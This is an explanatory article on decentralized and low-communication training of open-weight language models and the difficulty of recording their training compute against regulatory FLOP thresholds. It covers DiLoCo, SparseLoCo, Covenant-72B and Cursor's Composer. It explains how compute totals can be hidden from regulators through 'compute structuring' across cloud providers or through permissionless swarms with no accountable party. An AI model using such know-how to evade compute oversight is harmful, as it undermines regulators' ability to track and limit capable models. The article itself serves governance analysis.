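# Decentralized training on open-weight models and the limits of tracking its compute

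## What a compute ledger records and why released weights test it

Decentralized training means training an AI model on hardware that independent contributors pool over the internet, with little or no central control. Contributors can start from an existing model, because some developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish models as open weights, which means that anyone may download the parameters, run the model and train it further. This further training is called continued training, and the released model it starts from is the base model. A lineage is a released model together with every model trained from its weights.

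Several laws and proposed treaties impose duties or prohibitions based on how much computation went into a model. Applying them requires a compute ledger, a running record of the training compute attributed to a model, a developer or some other unit. When one company trains a model in its own data center and keeps the weights there, the ledger needs little more than one entry. Once the company releases the weights, further training compute may come from people who have never had contact with the company.

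### Counting training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. The training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. Six operations per parameter per token gives the standard estimate:

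C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a small example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

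The formula suits large "dense" models, in which every parameter helps process every token. It also works for continued training if D counts only the new tokens. If someone else downloaded that model and trained it on another 1.3 trillion tokens, the extra run would use about 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Why regulators count compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, and they use the scale of training as a stand-in. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system. They fall back on compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. Developers can estimate the total FLOP before a run begins, because they have to plan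 and reserve their chips in advance. The European Commission adds that compute combines model size and quantity of data into one number, which lets a regulator set one threshold instead of two.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) summarizes the case for governing compute in three properties. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and quantifiable. Ansari doubts how well this holds in practice, and finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical check on the compute figures that developers report.

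The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls as algorithms improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in two years. A fixed threshold would therefore exempt later models that are more capable than some it covered at first. This is one reason the EU AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, includes a power to amend the threshold. California's law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year.

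The main figures are these:

| Rule | FLOP | What it applies to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | above 10^25 | Cumulative training compute of a general-purpose model | Presumption of "high impact capabilities", with duties to assess and reduce risks |
| California SB 53 | above 10^26 | A foundation model, counting the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning | Model counts as a "frontier model"; developer owes transparency and incident reports |
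| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | above 10^24 | A training run | Prohibition |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | above 10^23 | A post-training run, including any training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibition |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | above 10^22 | A training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring |

The EU and California figures are training-compute thresholds. Training may exceed them, but doing so brings duties. The 10^24 and 10^23 figures are caps on training compute.

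The draft's 10^23 limit applies to every kind of continued training on an older model, because the draft defines "post-training" that broadly, though people often call it a limit on fine-tuning. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name compute limits, with caps on total training compute ranging from 10^24 to 10^27, but only this draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets a numerical cap on post-training.

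Scher and colleagues give open weights as their reason for the lower figure. They estimate that by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and both are free to download. They concede that no agreement could stop people from using such models, but they think it is feasible to stop people from modifying them heavily through further training.

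Feasibility depends partly on how much hardware a forbidden run would need, which is not very much. The same authors calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. At that speed they would pass 10^23 in about ten weeks.

### The three entries

Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 holds the product of some 4 × 10^24 FLOP without having spent any of it. If compute is to say anything about capability, the record has to connect what the new trainer spends with what is already in the weights. A ledger for a lineage therefore needs three entries for every run:

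- a parent model, meaning the base model from which the run started;
- an amount, in FLOP;
- a responsible trainer, the person or organization that answers for the run.

A compute ledger also needs a rule for what happens to its total when the weights are released. Release *freezes* the ledger if nobody adds later training compute to the total. It *transfers* the ledger if the next trainer takes over the total and adds their own compute to it. It *resets* the ledger if the next trainer starts a new total from zero.

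The choice of ledger can decide whether a threshold applies. In the earlier example, the 3.8-billion-parameter model is released at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and a stranger adds 3.0 × 10^22. A frozen ledger still shows 7.5 × 10^22, a transferred one shows 1.05 × 10^23, and a reset one shows 3.0 × 10^22. Only the transferred total exceeds a threshold of 10^23, although the finished model is the same in all three cases.

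Published proposals differ on whether to count a model's original compute when it is trained further. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds the compute of fine-tuning to that of the original model, while Scher and colleagues measure the continued training of an older model from zero. Using compute as a proxy for ability seems to favor Aguirre's method, since a model's abilities come from all of its training. But under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, counting the original compute would put DeepSeek-R1 over the limit before any further training, and every later adjustment, however trivial, would be a violation. Restarting the count with a lower cap at least leaves room for small changes.

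### An ordinary company as the next trainer

None of the three entries is easy to fill in, even when the next trainer is a well-known business. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out only after Moonshot employees examined the model; eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. Moonshot then confirmed the connection in a friendly public statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time.

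The question had also come up in October 2025, when Cursor released the original Composer and somebody asked one of its researchers whether the model was a fine-tune of an existing open one. Willison noted at the time that the researcher replied that the company's main focus was on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This didn't identify a parent model, so that entry in the ledger stayed blank.

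Cursor has described the amount of compute in proportions. eWeek reports the company as saying that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. The Decoder reports a different quantity, a quarter of the *pretraining* (the initial training on large quantities of text). For the next version, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the compute to additional training on top of the same Kimi base. If the remaining 15% is Moonshot's share, the total is about 6.7 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, and a ledger that stopped at Moonshot's release would miss most of the compute in the finished model.

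Converting that ratio to FLOP requires a compute figure for Kimi K2.5. The result can't be checked against 6ND because D is missing. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, lists the data for the additional pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed.

A compute ledger also has to name the trainer. Moonshot made the base model, and Cursor designed and ordered the further training. But according to Moonshot's statement, as quoted by Willison, Cursor accessed the model through a reinforcement-learning platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks AI. Cursor is the obvious name to record, though Fireworks may well have better records of what the machines did, and legal definitions of "provider" and "developer" only partly settle whom to name. The recorded name can also go out of date. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*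 mentioned a plan by SpaceX to acquire Cursor for $60 billion, and the purchase has since gone through.

Still, this was a favorable case because Cursor has a legal identity, a product to sell and a reputation to protect. It corrected the record within days of outsiders objecting.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Two different practices can spread a training run over many places, and writers on AI policy have often confused them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish them using a grid whose axes are the number of parties contributing to a run and the number of locations holding the hardware.

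| | Hardware in one location | Hardware in many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralized (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| Many parties | Multi-party centralized (hypothetical) | Decentralized (Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1) |

In distributed training, one organization controls several distant sites. Large AI companies have turned to it because a single site can struggle to supply enough electricity for their biggest runs. In decentralized training, the hardware belongs to independent contributors, called peers, who together form a swarm. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, this way on hardware across several continents. Both approaches rely on the same recent methods for training with little communication between machines.

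For a ledger, the number of parties matters more than the number of places. A company that trains across five data centers may try to hide this, for instance by splitting the work among cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring and expect the new methods to make it easier. But the total still exists somewhere in the company, and a ledger could list it under the company's name. In decentralized training, the subject of this reference, there may be no total and no single party to list.

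The boundary is less clear than the grid suggests. Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as having no central coordinating entity, but note that no protocol had fully achieved this by mid-2025. A run may still pass its updates through a single server, or depend on an organization that assigns tasks and monitors the machines. Someone keeping a compute ledger will therefore often find a person or organization near the center of a swarm, but it is harder to establish whether they control the run or only wrote the software and announced the start date.

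Of the three entries, a swarm probably complicates the parent least. Every peer that trains a full copy of the model needs the starting weights, and a project that recruits strangers can hardly hide what they are working on from all of them.

The amount of compute is harder to establish in a permissionless swarm, where peers join without prior approval and the network can reorganize itself and keep running when a machine drops out. The total is a sum over a changing collection of hardware, which may include consumer graphics cards as well as data-center chips. Each owner can vouch for at most one part of that total.

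In a true peer-to-peer network, the participants start the tasks, coordinate them and check one another's work. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network could train a model with no one obvious for regulators to hold accountable and no obvious way for them to intervene. They also write that government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and adequate defenses develop. The possible benefits they list include wider access to AI and a check on the power of the largest companies.

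## How models are trained over ordinary internet connections

Training one model on scattered computers requires keeping many copies of it in agreement. With the standard method, doing this for a large model over home internet connections would take thousands of years. Since 2023, researchers have cut the amount of data these computers must exchange by factors of hundreds or thousands. Their methods differ in whether any one machine has information about the whole run, which matters to anyone trying to record how much compute the run uses.

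### Why ordinary training fails over the internet

The usual way to spread training across many chips is data parallelism. Every worker (a chip or a group of chips) holds a copy of the model and, at each step, processes its own share of a batch of text. The worker then runs a backward pass to compute a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter. The workers average their gradients, apply the same update and begin the next step with identical copies.

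A gradient is as long as the model itself, and the workers have to exchange one at every step. Inside a data center this is bearable, because the links there carry hundreds of gigabits per second (Gbps). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen at 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical home upload speed. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. With 32 bits per number, and one trip up and one down:

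2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 8 days per update

At that rate the run would take about 5,000 years, not counting the training itself. Peers willing to wait ten minutes per update could train a model of about 600 million parameters.

### DiLoCo

Most current methods descend from DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a family of techniques for training on data that stays on many separate devices. They let each worker train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. One round goes like this:

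1. Every worker starts from the same weights, θ. These can be random numbers or the weights of a released base model.
2. Each worker trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, called inner steps. Worker r ends up with weights θᵣ.
3. It subtracts the new weights from the old ones. The difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients.
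5. They apply the average to θ in a single outer step, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

Suppose a parameter starts at 2.00, and two workers move it to 1.90 and 1.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that from 2.00 gives 1.92, the average of the two new values. DiLoCo's outer step also uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total of past pseudo-gradients and takes larger steps in directions where successive rounds agree. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers, and Nesterov momentum worked best.

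In the main experiment, eight workers continued training a 150-million-parameter model that had already been trained for 24,000 steps, running 128 rounds of 500 steps each. The finished model had a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and data reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. A single worker that made all the updates in sequence reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

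Exchanging every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to about ten, which is still far too long. The 2023 experiments also only tested models of up to 400 million parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that larger models would need in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). For chips to spend half their time computing when training a 671-billion-parameter model, data parallelism needs about 324 Gbps, while DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needs 1.7 Gbps. A link between two data centers can easily be that fast, but 1.7 Gbps is almost thirty times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

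### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

The 2023 version is now mostly a starting point for later methods. Its workers stop training while they exchange the whole model at once, so one slow or broken machine holds up all the others.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) reduced the time workers spend waiting for updates. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronized the fragments in turn. With 100 inner steps and two fragments, for example, the workers exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The workers keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it when it arrives. They also compress each number they send to four bits, one for the sign and three for the rough size.

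Researchers tested Streaming DiLoCo on a one-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens. It reached the same loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) as data parallelism while exchanging about 400 times less data, 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. They calculate that over a 1 Gbps link, the run would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism and under nine with Streaming DiLoCo. However, most of these experiments used only two workers, and the researchers say the most important next step is to increase that number.

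*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, removes the need for workers to stay in step. Groups of chips called learners train at their own speeds and send fragments to a central program, the syncer. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and then allows a short grace period for others to catch up. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens since the last exchange and sends the merged fragment back. A learner that fails is left out of the average until it recovers.

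The team simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so failures occurred more than once a minute across the system. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training. The figure for data parallelism was 58%, even in a version that can continue without its failed chips. Test scores for a five-billion-parameter model were nearly identical under the two methods. Google has also used the method between real sites, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

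The syncer would be well suited to keeping a compute ledger. Every learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed, so the syncer's log contains D, the token count in C ≈ 6ND. But this is distributed training in which one company runs all the learners and has no reason to doubt their reports. A swarm of participants who don't know each other would need another way to establish that trust.

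Some newer designs keep a central server, while others have workers exchange updates directly. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes a system for several institutions in which a cloud server holds the authoritative copy of the model. The institutions send it only compressed differences, over outgoing connections that their firewalls already allow. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) present GASLoC, a method in which each worker swaps updates with a few randomly chosen others, which computer scientists call gossip. They report results competitive with DiLoCo. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* combines a round of gossip that runs in the background with a second round that makes the workers wait while their copies of the model move closer together. It reports tests on models of up to about a billion parameters.

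In gossip-based training, the copies of the model may never all agree at the same time, and there may be no single machine that every update passes through. Anyone keeping a ledger of the compute would then have to collect the figures from the peers one by one.

### SparseLoCo

Groups of computers training a model over the open internet have mostly tried to shrink the messages they send each other. One way is to round each number to fewer bits. Another is to send only some of the numbers, which is called sparsification. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, rounding to four bits did no measurable harm, but setting values to zero clearly hurt the model.

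Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found a way to make sparsification work. They noticed that it clashes with DiLoCo's outer momentum, and they suspect that the momentum keeps pushing in the directions of the few large values that got through. Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum. Instead each peer remembers what it has not yet sent and adds it to the next message, a technique called error feedback. In symbols, for peer r:

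Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (average of sᵣ over all peers)

The first line is the pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo. The second adds the peer's store of unsent changes, eᵣ, shrunk slightly by a factor β. Top-k then keeps the k largest values in each block, and Q rounds them to a few bits to give the message sᵣ. The third line puts the unsent remainder back in the store, where a small change that keeps pointing the same way builds up until it is large enough to send. In the last line, all the peers subtract the average message, scaled by an outer learning rate α, and arrive at the same new model.

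An older method, DeMo ("decoupled momentum"), also holds back small changes until they add up. It is part of DisTrO, Nous Research's family of low-communication optimizers. DeMo splits each block of values into wave-like components, sends the strongest and keeps the rest. Unlike DiLoCo, it sends a message at every training step. Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model trained by eight workers on 10 billion tokens. The totals here are message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

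| Method | Size of one message | Exchanges | Total per worker | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 inner steps | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 inner steps | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

In a comparison by its developers, SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism with about a nine-hundredth of the traffic. The result depends on the settings. For example, with 16 workers and 50 inner steps, SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo when it sent 12.5% of the values (a loss of 2.80 against 2.87) but did worse when it sent 1.56% (2.92).

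#### The message size in Covenant-72B

The largest test of SparseLoCo so far is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters that a permissionless swarm trained from scratch. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the settings. Each round had 30 inner steps, β was 0.95, and α was 1 for most of the run. From every block of 4,096 values a peer sent the 64 largest, or 1.56%. Each of those took 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2^12 = 4,096. That makes:

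64 × (2 + 12) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

For the whole model, this comes to about 2 GB per peer per round. The same pseudo-gradient at 32 bits per value would be 291 GB, 146 times as much. Most of the message now consists of the values' positions, because the values themselves take up so few bits.

Each peer uploaded its message to cloud storage instead of connecting to the others directly. A validator chose which messages would count, and all the peers downloaded the chosen ones. Lidin and colleagues report that, with 20 peers, each round took 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the hardware was computing about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, a model about a seventh of the size, was trained using DiLoCo with 8-bit values and needed 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of computing.

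The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the paper's bandwidth limits of 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up for each node. Uploading 2 GB at 110 Mbps takes about 145 seconds, and downloading about 38 GB of messages from 19 other peers at 500 Mbps takes about ten minutes. Encoding the positions more efficiently wouldn't reduce the upload to 70 seconds, since it would take 97 seconds even at the theoretical minimum of 7.36 bits per position.

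Each peer had at least eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). If the bandwidth limits applied to each GPU separately, the upload would take about 18 seconds and the download 76, and the numbers would roughly fit. But Lidin and colleagues and Sarfi and colleagues both state the limits per node. Sarfi and colleagues also describe what looks like the same 70 seconds as a test measurement on a 70-billion-parameter model. Message size is probably a better starting point for using Covenant-72B to estimate what connection a peer needs. Fetching 38 GB in 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gbps. If the upload and download ran one after the other on a 500 Mbps line, the hardware would be computing only a little over 60% of the time.

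### Splitting the model between peers

In all of these methods, every worker holds a full copy of the model and the optimizer's data for each parameter. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, the weights and the two running averages that the usual optimizer keeps would take about 870 GB at four bytes per number. DiLoCo's outer step adds two more numbers per parameter. Each worker therefore has to be a powerful server, and someone with a single gaming GPU can't take part.

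Model parallelism divides the model among peers, so no peer has to hold all of it. In the most common form, pipeline parallelism, one peer holds the first few layers, the next holds the following few, and so on. Each peer runs its input through its layers and passes the results, called activations, to the next peer. In the backward pass, gradients return along the same path. Long (2024) points out in *Decentralized Training Looms* that one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes only about 2 GB, which fits easily on a consumer graphics card. Long, who writes for Pluralis Research, a company that builds such systems, argues that there is no fundamental obstacle to training large models this way.

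Traffic in a pipeline depends on the number of tokens, while DiLoCo's traffic depends on the number of parameters and how often the workers synchronize. Covenant-72B has a layer width of 8,192, so at 16 bits per value, the activations for one token take about 130,000 bits. A 200 Mbps connection could carry the activations for about 1,500 tokens per second in one direction, which is slow for training on hundreds of billions of tokens.

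As layers get wider, the activations that peers exchange grow in proportion to the width, but the computation grows with its square, so peers with wider layers spend a smaller share of their time communicating. SWARM, a 2023 pipeline method, relies on this. It also assigns the same layers to several peers and routes work around peers that are slow or have left. According to Long, SWARM-style training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200 Mbps links was about half as fast as normal, and heavy compression made the slowdown negligible.

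The second is to compress the activations. Pluralis's Protocol Models force each layer's activations into a small subspace, so that far fewer numbers can describe them. Epoch AI puts the reduction at up to 100 times, which would raise the limit in the example above from 1,500 tokens per second to about 150,000. Pluralis has used the method to train models of around eight billion parameters, one of them on volunteers' hardware.

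Some other projects give each peer a few of the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Pluralis has also experimented with splitting long texts between peers.

In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every peer has the complete starting weights. With model parallelism, a ledger can't always rely on that. A peer with three layers out of eighty can't run the model or compare it with a public release, and may know which parent model was used only because the organizers named it.

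### Continued training and reinforcement learning

Starting from open weights avoids most of the communication needed to train a model from scratch. In SparseLoCo, the size of each message depends on the model, and the number of messages depends on how much new text the peers train on. Covenant-72B took about 6,190 rounds to train on 1.1 trillion tokens, so a peer that took part in every round would have uploaded about 12 terabytes. The company then fine-tuned the model on another 14.8 billion tokens outside the swarm. Doing this in the swarm with the same settings would have taken about 80 rounds and 165 GB of uploads per peer. A new peer would also have to download the base model once, which is about 145 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

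Continued training suits slow links mainly because there is less training to do. Each peer still needs the same connection speed in each round, and DiLoCo works only slightly better when it starts from a pretrained model. In the 2023 experiments, starting from random weights made the final perplexity only about 0.1 worse. Long adds that small fine-tunes of open models are useful in themselves and run on the same infrastructure as large runs, so a swarm can begin with them and grow.

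With reinforcement learning, some peers can send much less data. In the common form for language models, the model generates several answers to the same problem and a program scores them, for instance by checking a mathematical result. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Peers that only generate answers download the current weights and send back text instead of gradients. An answer of 10,000 tokens is tens of kilobytes, compared with 2 GB for a Covenant-72B message. These peers also don't have to coordinate with one another, because each answer is a separate job.

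Peers still have to receive the model's weights. A 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which takes well over two hours to download at 60 Mbps. Asynchronous reinforcement learning eases this by letting peers keep writing answers with old weights, often two to five updates behind, while the new ones arrive. If updates come every few minutes, a peer on a home connection will still fall too far behind.

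Writing the answers takes more GPU time than training on them, according to Epoch AI. A forward pass needs only half as many operations as a backward pass, but the model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each one. Trainers also discard many answers, because if all the answers to a problem get the same score, the scores don't show which way to adjust the model. Prime Intellect discarded such groups in its INTELLECT-2 run, which continued the training of an open 32-billion-parameter model. In that run, the peers writing answers used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training.

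With this division of labor, one organization can perform the updates on a small group of machines it controls, while most of the hardware belongs to strangers. The organization could easily record every update, but a 6ND estimate that counted only the tokens in those updates would miss most of the computation.

### The price in extra compute

When workers train separately for a while, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them recovers only part of what each has learned. The shortfall grows with the number of workers. Charles and colleagues measured this for DiLoCo with 30 inner steps, on models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with one replica (a full copy of the model, however many chips it runs on) reached a loss of 2.317, while training with eight replicas on the same number of tokens reached 2.351.

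Small differences in loss like these take a lot of compute to make up, because loss falls slowly with scale. Epoch AI calculates from the study's results that going from one replica to eight is like dividing training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a centralized one (10,000 is about 8^4.4, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6). Epoch AI calls this estimate naive.

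Another route to the same quantity is the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results, with M for the number of replicas:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To keep the loss constant as the number of replicas M grows, the parameter count N has to grow in proportion to M^0.118. The study used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of N, or as M^0.236. Compute therefore rises by a factor of 1.6 for eight replicas and almost 9 for 10,000. A small change in the fit moves the factor for 10,000 replicas from 6 to 9, so neither figure is very reliable.

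Charles and colleagues tested at most eight replicas on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, and at most four on the 4-billion and 10-billion models, so the extrapolation to 10,000 replicas goes to 1,250 times their largest count. They also found that formulas with a different form predicted held-out results better, and they leave finding the right form as an open problem. Sarfi and colleagues tested up to 32 workers with a 512-million-parameter model, and the best SparseLoCo loss rose from 2.78 with eight workers to 2.88 with 32. In the original DiLoCo paper, going from 8 to 64 replicas used eight times the compute and data but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

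One reason to expect a smaller penalty is that it shrinks as models grow. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than under data parallelism for the smallest model and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. Google's team found no clear loss of quality with eight learners on models of up to nine billion parameters. A swarm of 10,000 machines also doesn't need 10,000 replicas, because a pipeline could join many small machines into one replica. Covenant-72B averaged fewer than 17 contributing peers per round, each with at least eight GPUs.

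For the same number of FLOP, then, a swarm will usually produce a somewhat weaker model than a data center would. A ledger that uses compute as a proxy for capability will slightly overstate the capability of the swarm's model, and a FLOP cap will limit the swarm slightly more. Better algorithms can offset this penalty fairly quickly. At threefold a year, the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, they offset a 1.5-fold penalty in under five months and a sixfold penalty in about 20 months.

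## How large internet training runs are and how large they could become

The largest training run that any swarm has publicly finished is Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and half of the 10^24 at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. Like most of the well-known internet runs, it started from random weights. Only a few runs have continued training a released model, and these are the ones that add entries to an existing model's compute record.

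The table covers both kinds. Its FLOP column lists 6ND estimates based on the published sizes. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Parameters | New tokens | FLOP | Peers | Who could join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | Up to 14 | Approved participants | MMLU 32.7% |
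| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Not given | Approved participants | MMLU 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 per round, at least 70 in all | Anyone | MMLU 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 in all | Anyone | Finished in 40 days |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 | Nobody from outside | Stopped after two days |
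| INTELLECT-2, from QwQ-32B | 32 billion | Not given | Not given | More than 800 | Outside contributors | Largest decentralized reinforcement-learning run as of late 2025 |
| Hermes 4.3, from Seed-OSS-36B-Base | 36 billion | Not given | Not given | 24 | Not given | Outscored a centrally trained version |

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

Prime Intellect launched INTELLECT-1 as a tenfold scale-up of its own one-billion-parameter experiment. Hugging Face, Arcee and other companies contributed hardware. Lidin and colleagues list the participants as whitelisted, meaning approved in advance, although the launch announcement invited anyone to contribute. They count at most 14 nodes, with 112 H100 chips in total. Epoch AI estimates from the published test scores that the model is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of compute at around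 the same time.

Consilience 40B used almost five times as much compute but did no better than guessing on MMLU. Nous Research trained it on Psyche, a network that coordinates its peers through the Solana blockchain. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company calls Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run up to that time, but treats it mainly as proof that the network could handle a large model. Nous Research then changed its goal "from provability to performance".

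Covenant-72B was the first of these runs to produce a model competitive with centrally trained models of its size. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, an early report from the project, gives a launch date of September 12, 2025 and a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. The run ended at about 1.1 trillion. Partway through, fewer peers took part than the schedule assumed, so the organizers held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps to allow more time.

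The settings that Lidin and colleagues published show how fast the swarm was at full strength. In each round, 20 peers each processed 30 batches of 192 passages, with 2,048 tokens per passage. Including communication, a round took 1,270 seconds:

20 × 30 × 192 × 2,048 ÷ 1,270 ≈ 186,000 tokens per second

6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × 186,000 ≈ 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about ten weeks, but almost six months passed between the launch and the announcement of the finished model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* dates the announcement to March 10, 2026. Rounds averaged 16.9 contributing peers instead of 20, which adds about two weeks. Interruptions, fine-tuning and testing may account for the rest.

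Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360 K2, which were both trained in ordinary clusters. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model from an open research project and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. By 6ND, LLaMA-2-70B took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and K2 took 5.5 × 10^23, both more than Covenant-72B. The scores are percentages of correct answers, with no worked examples in the prompt.

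| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
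| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

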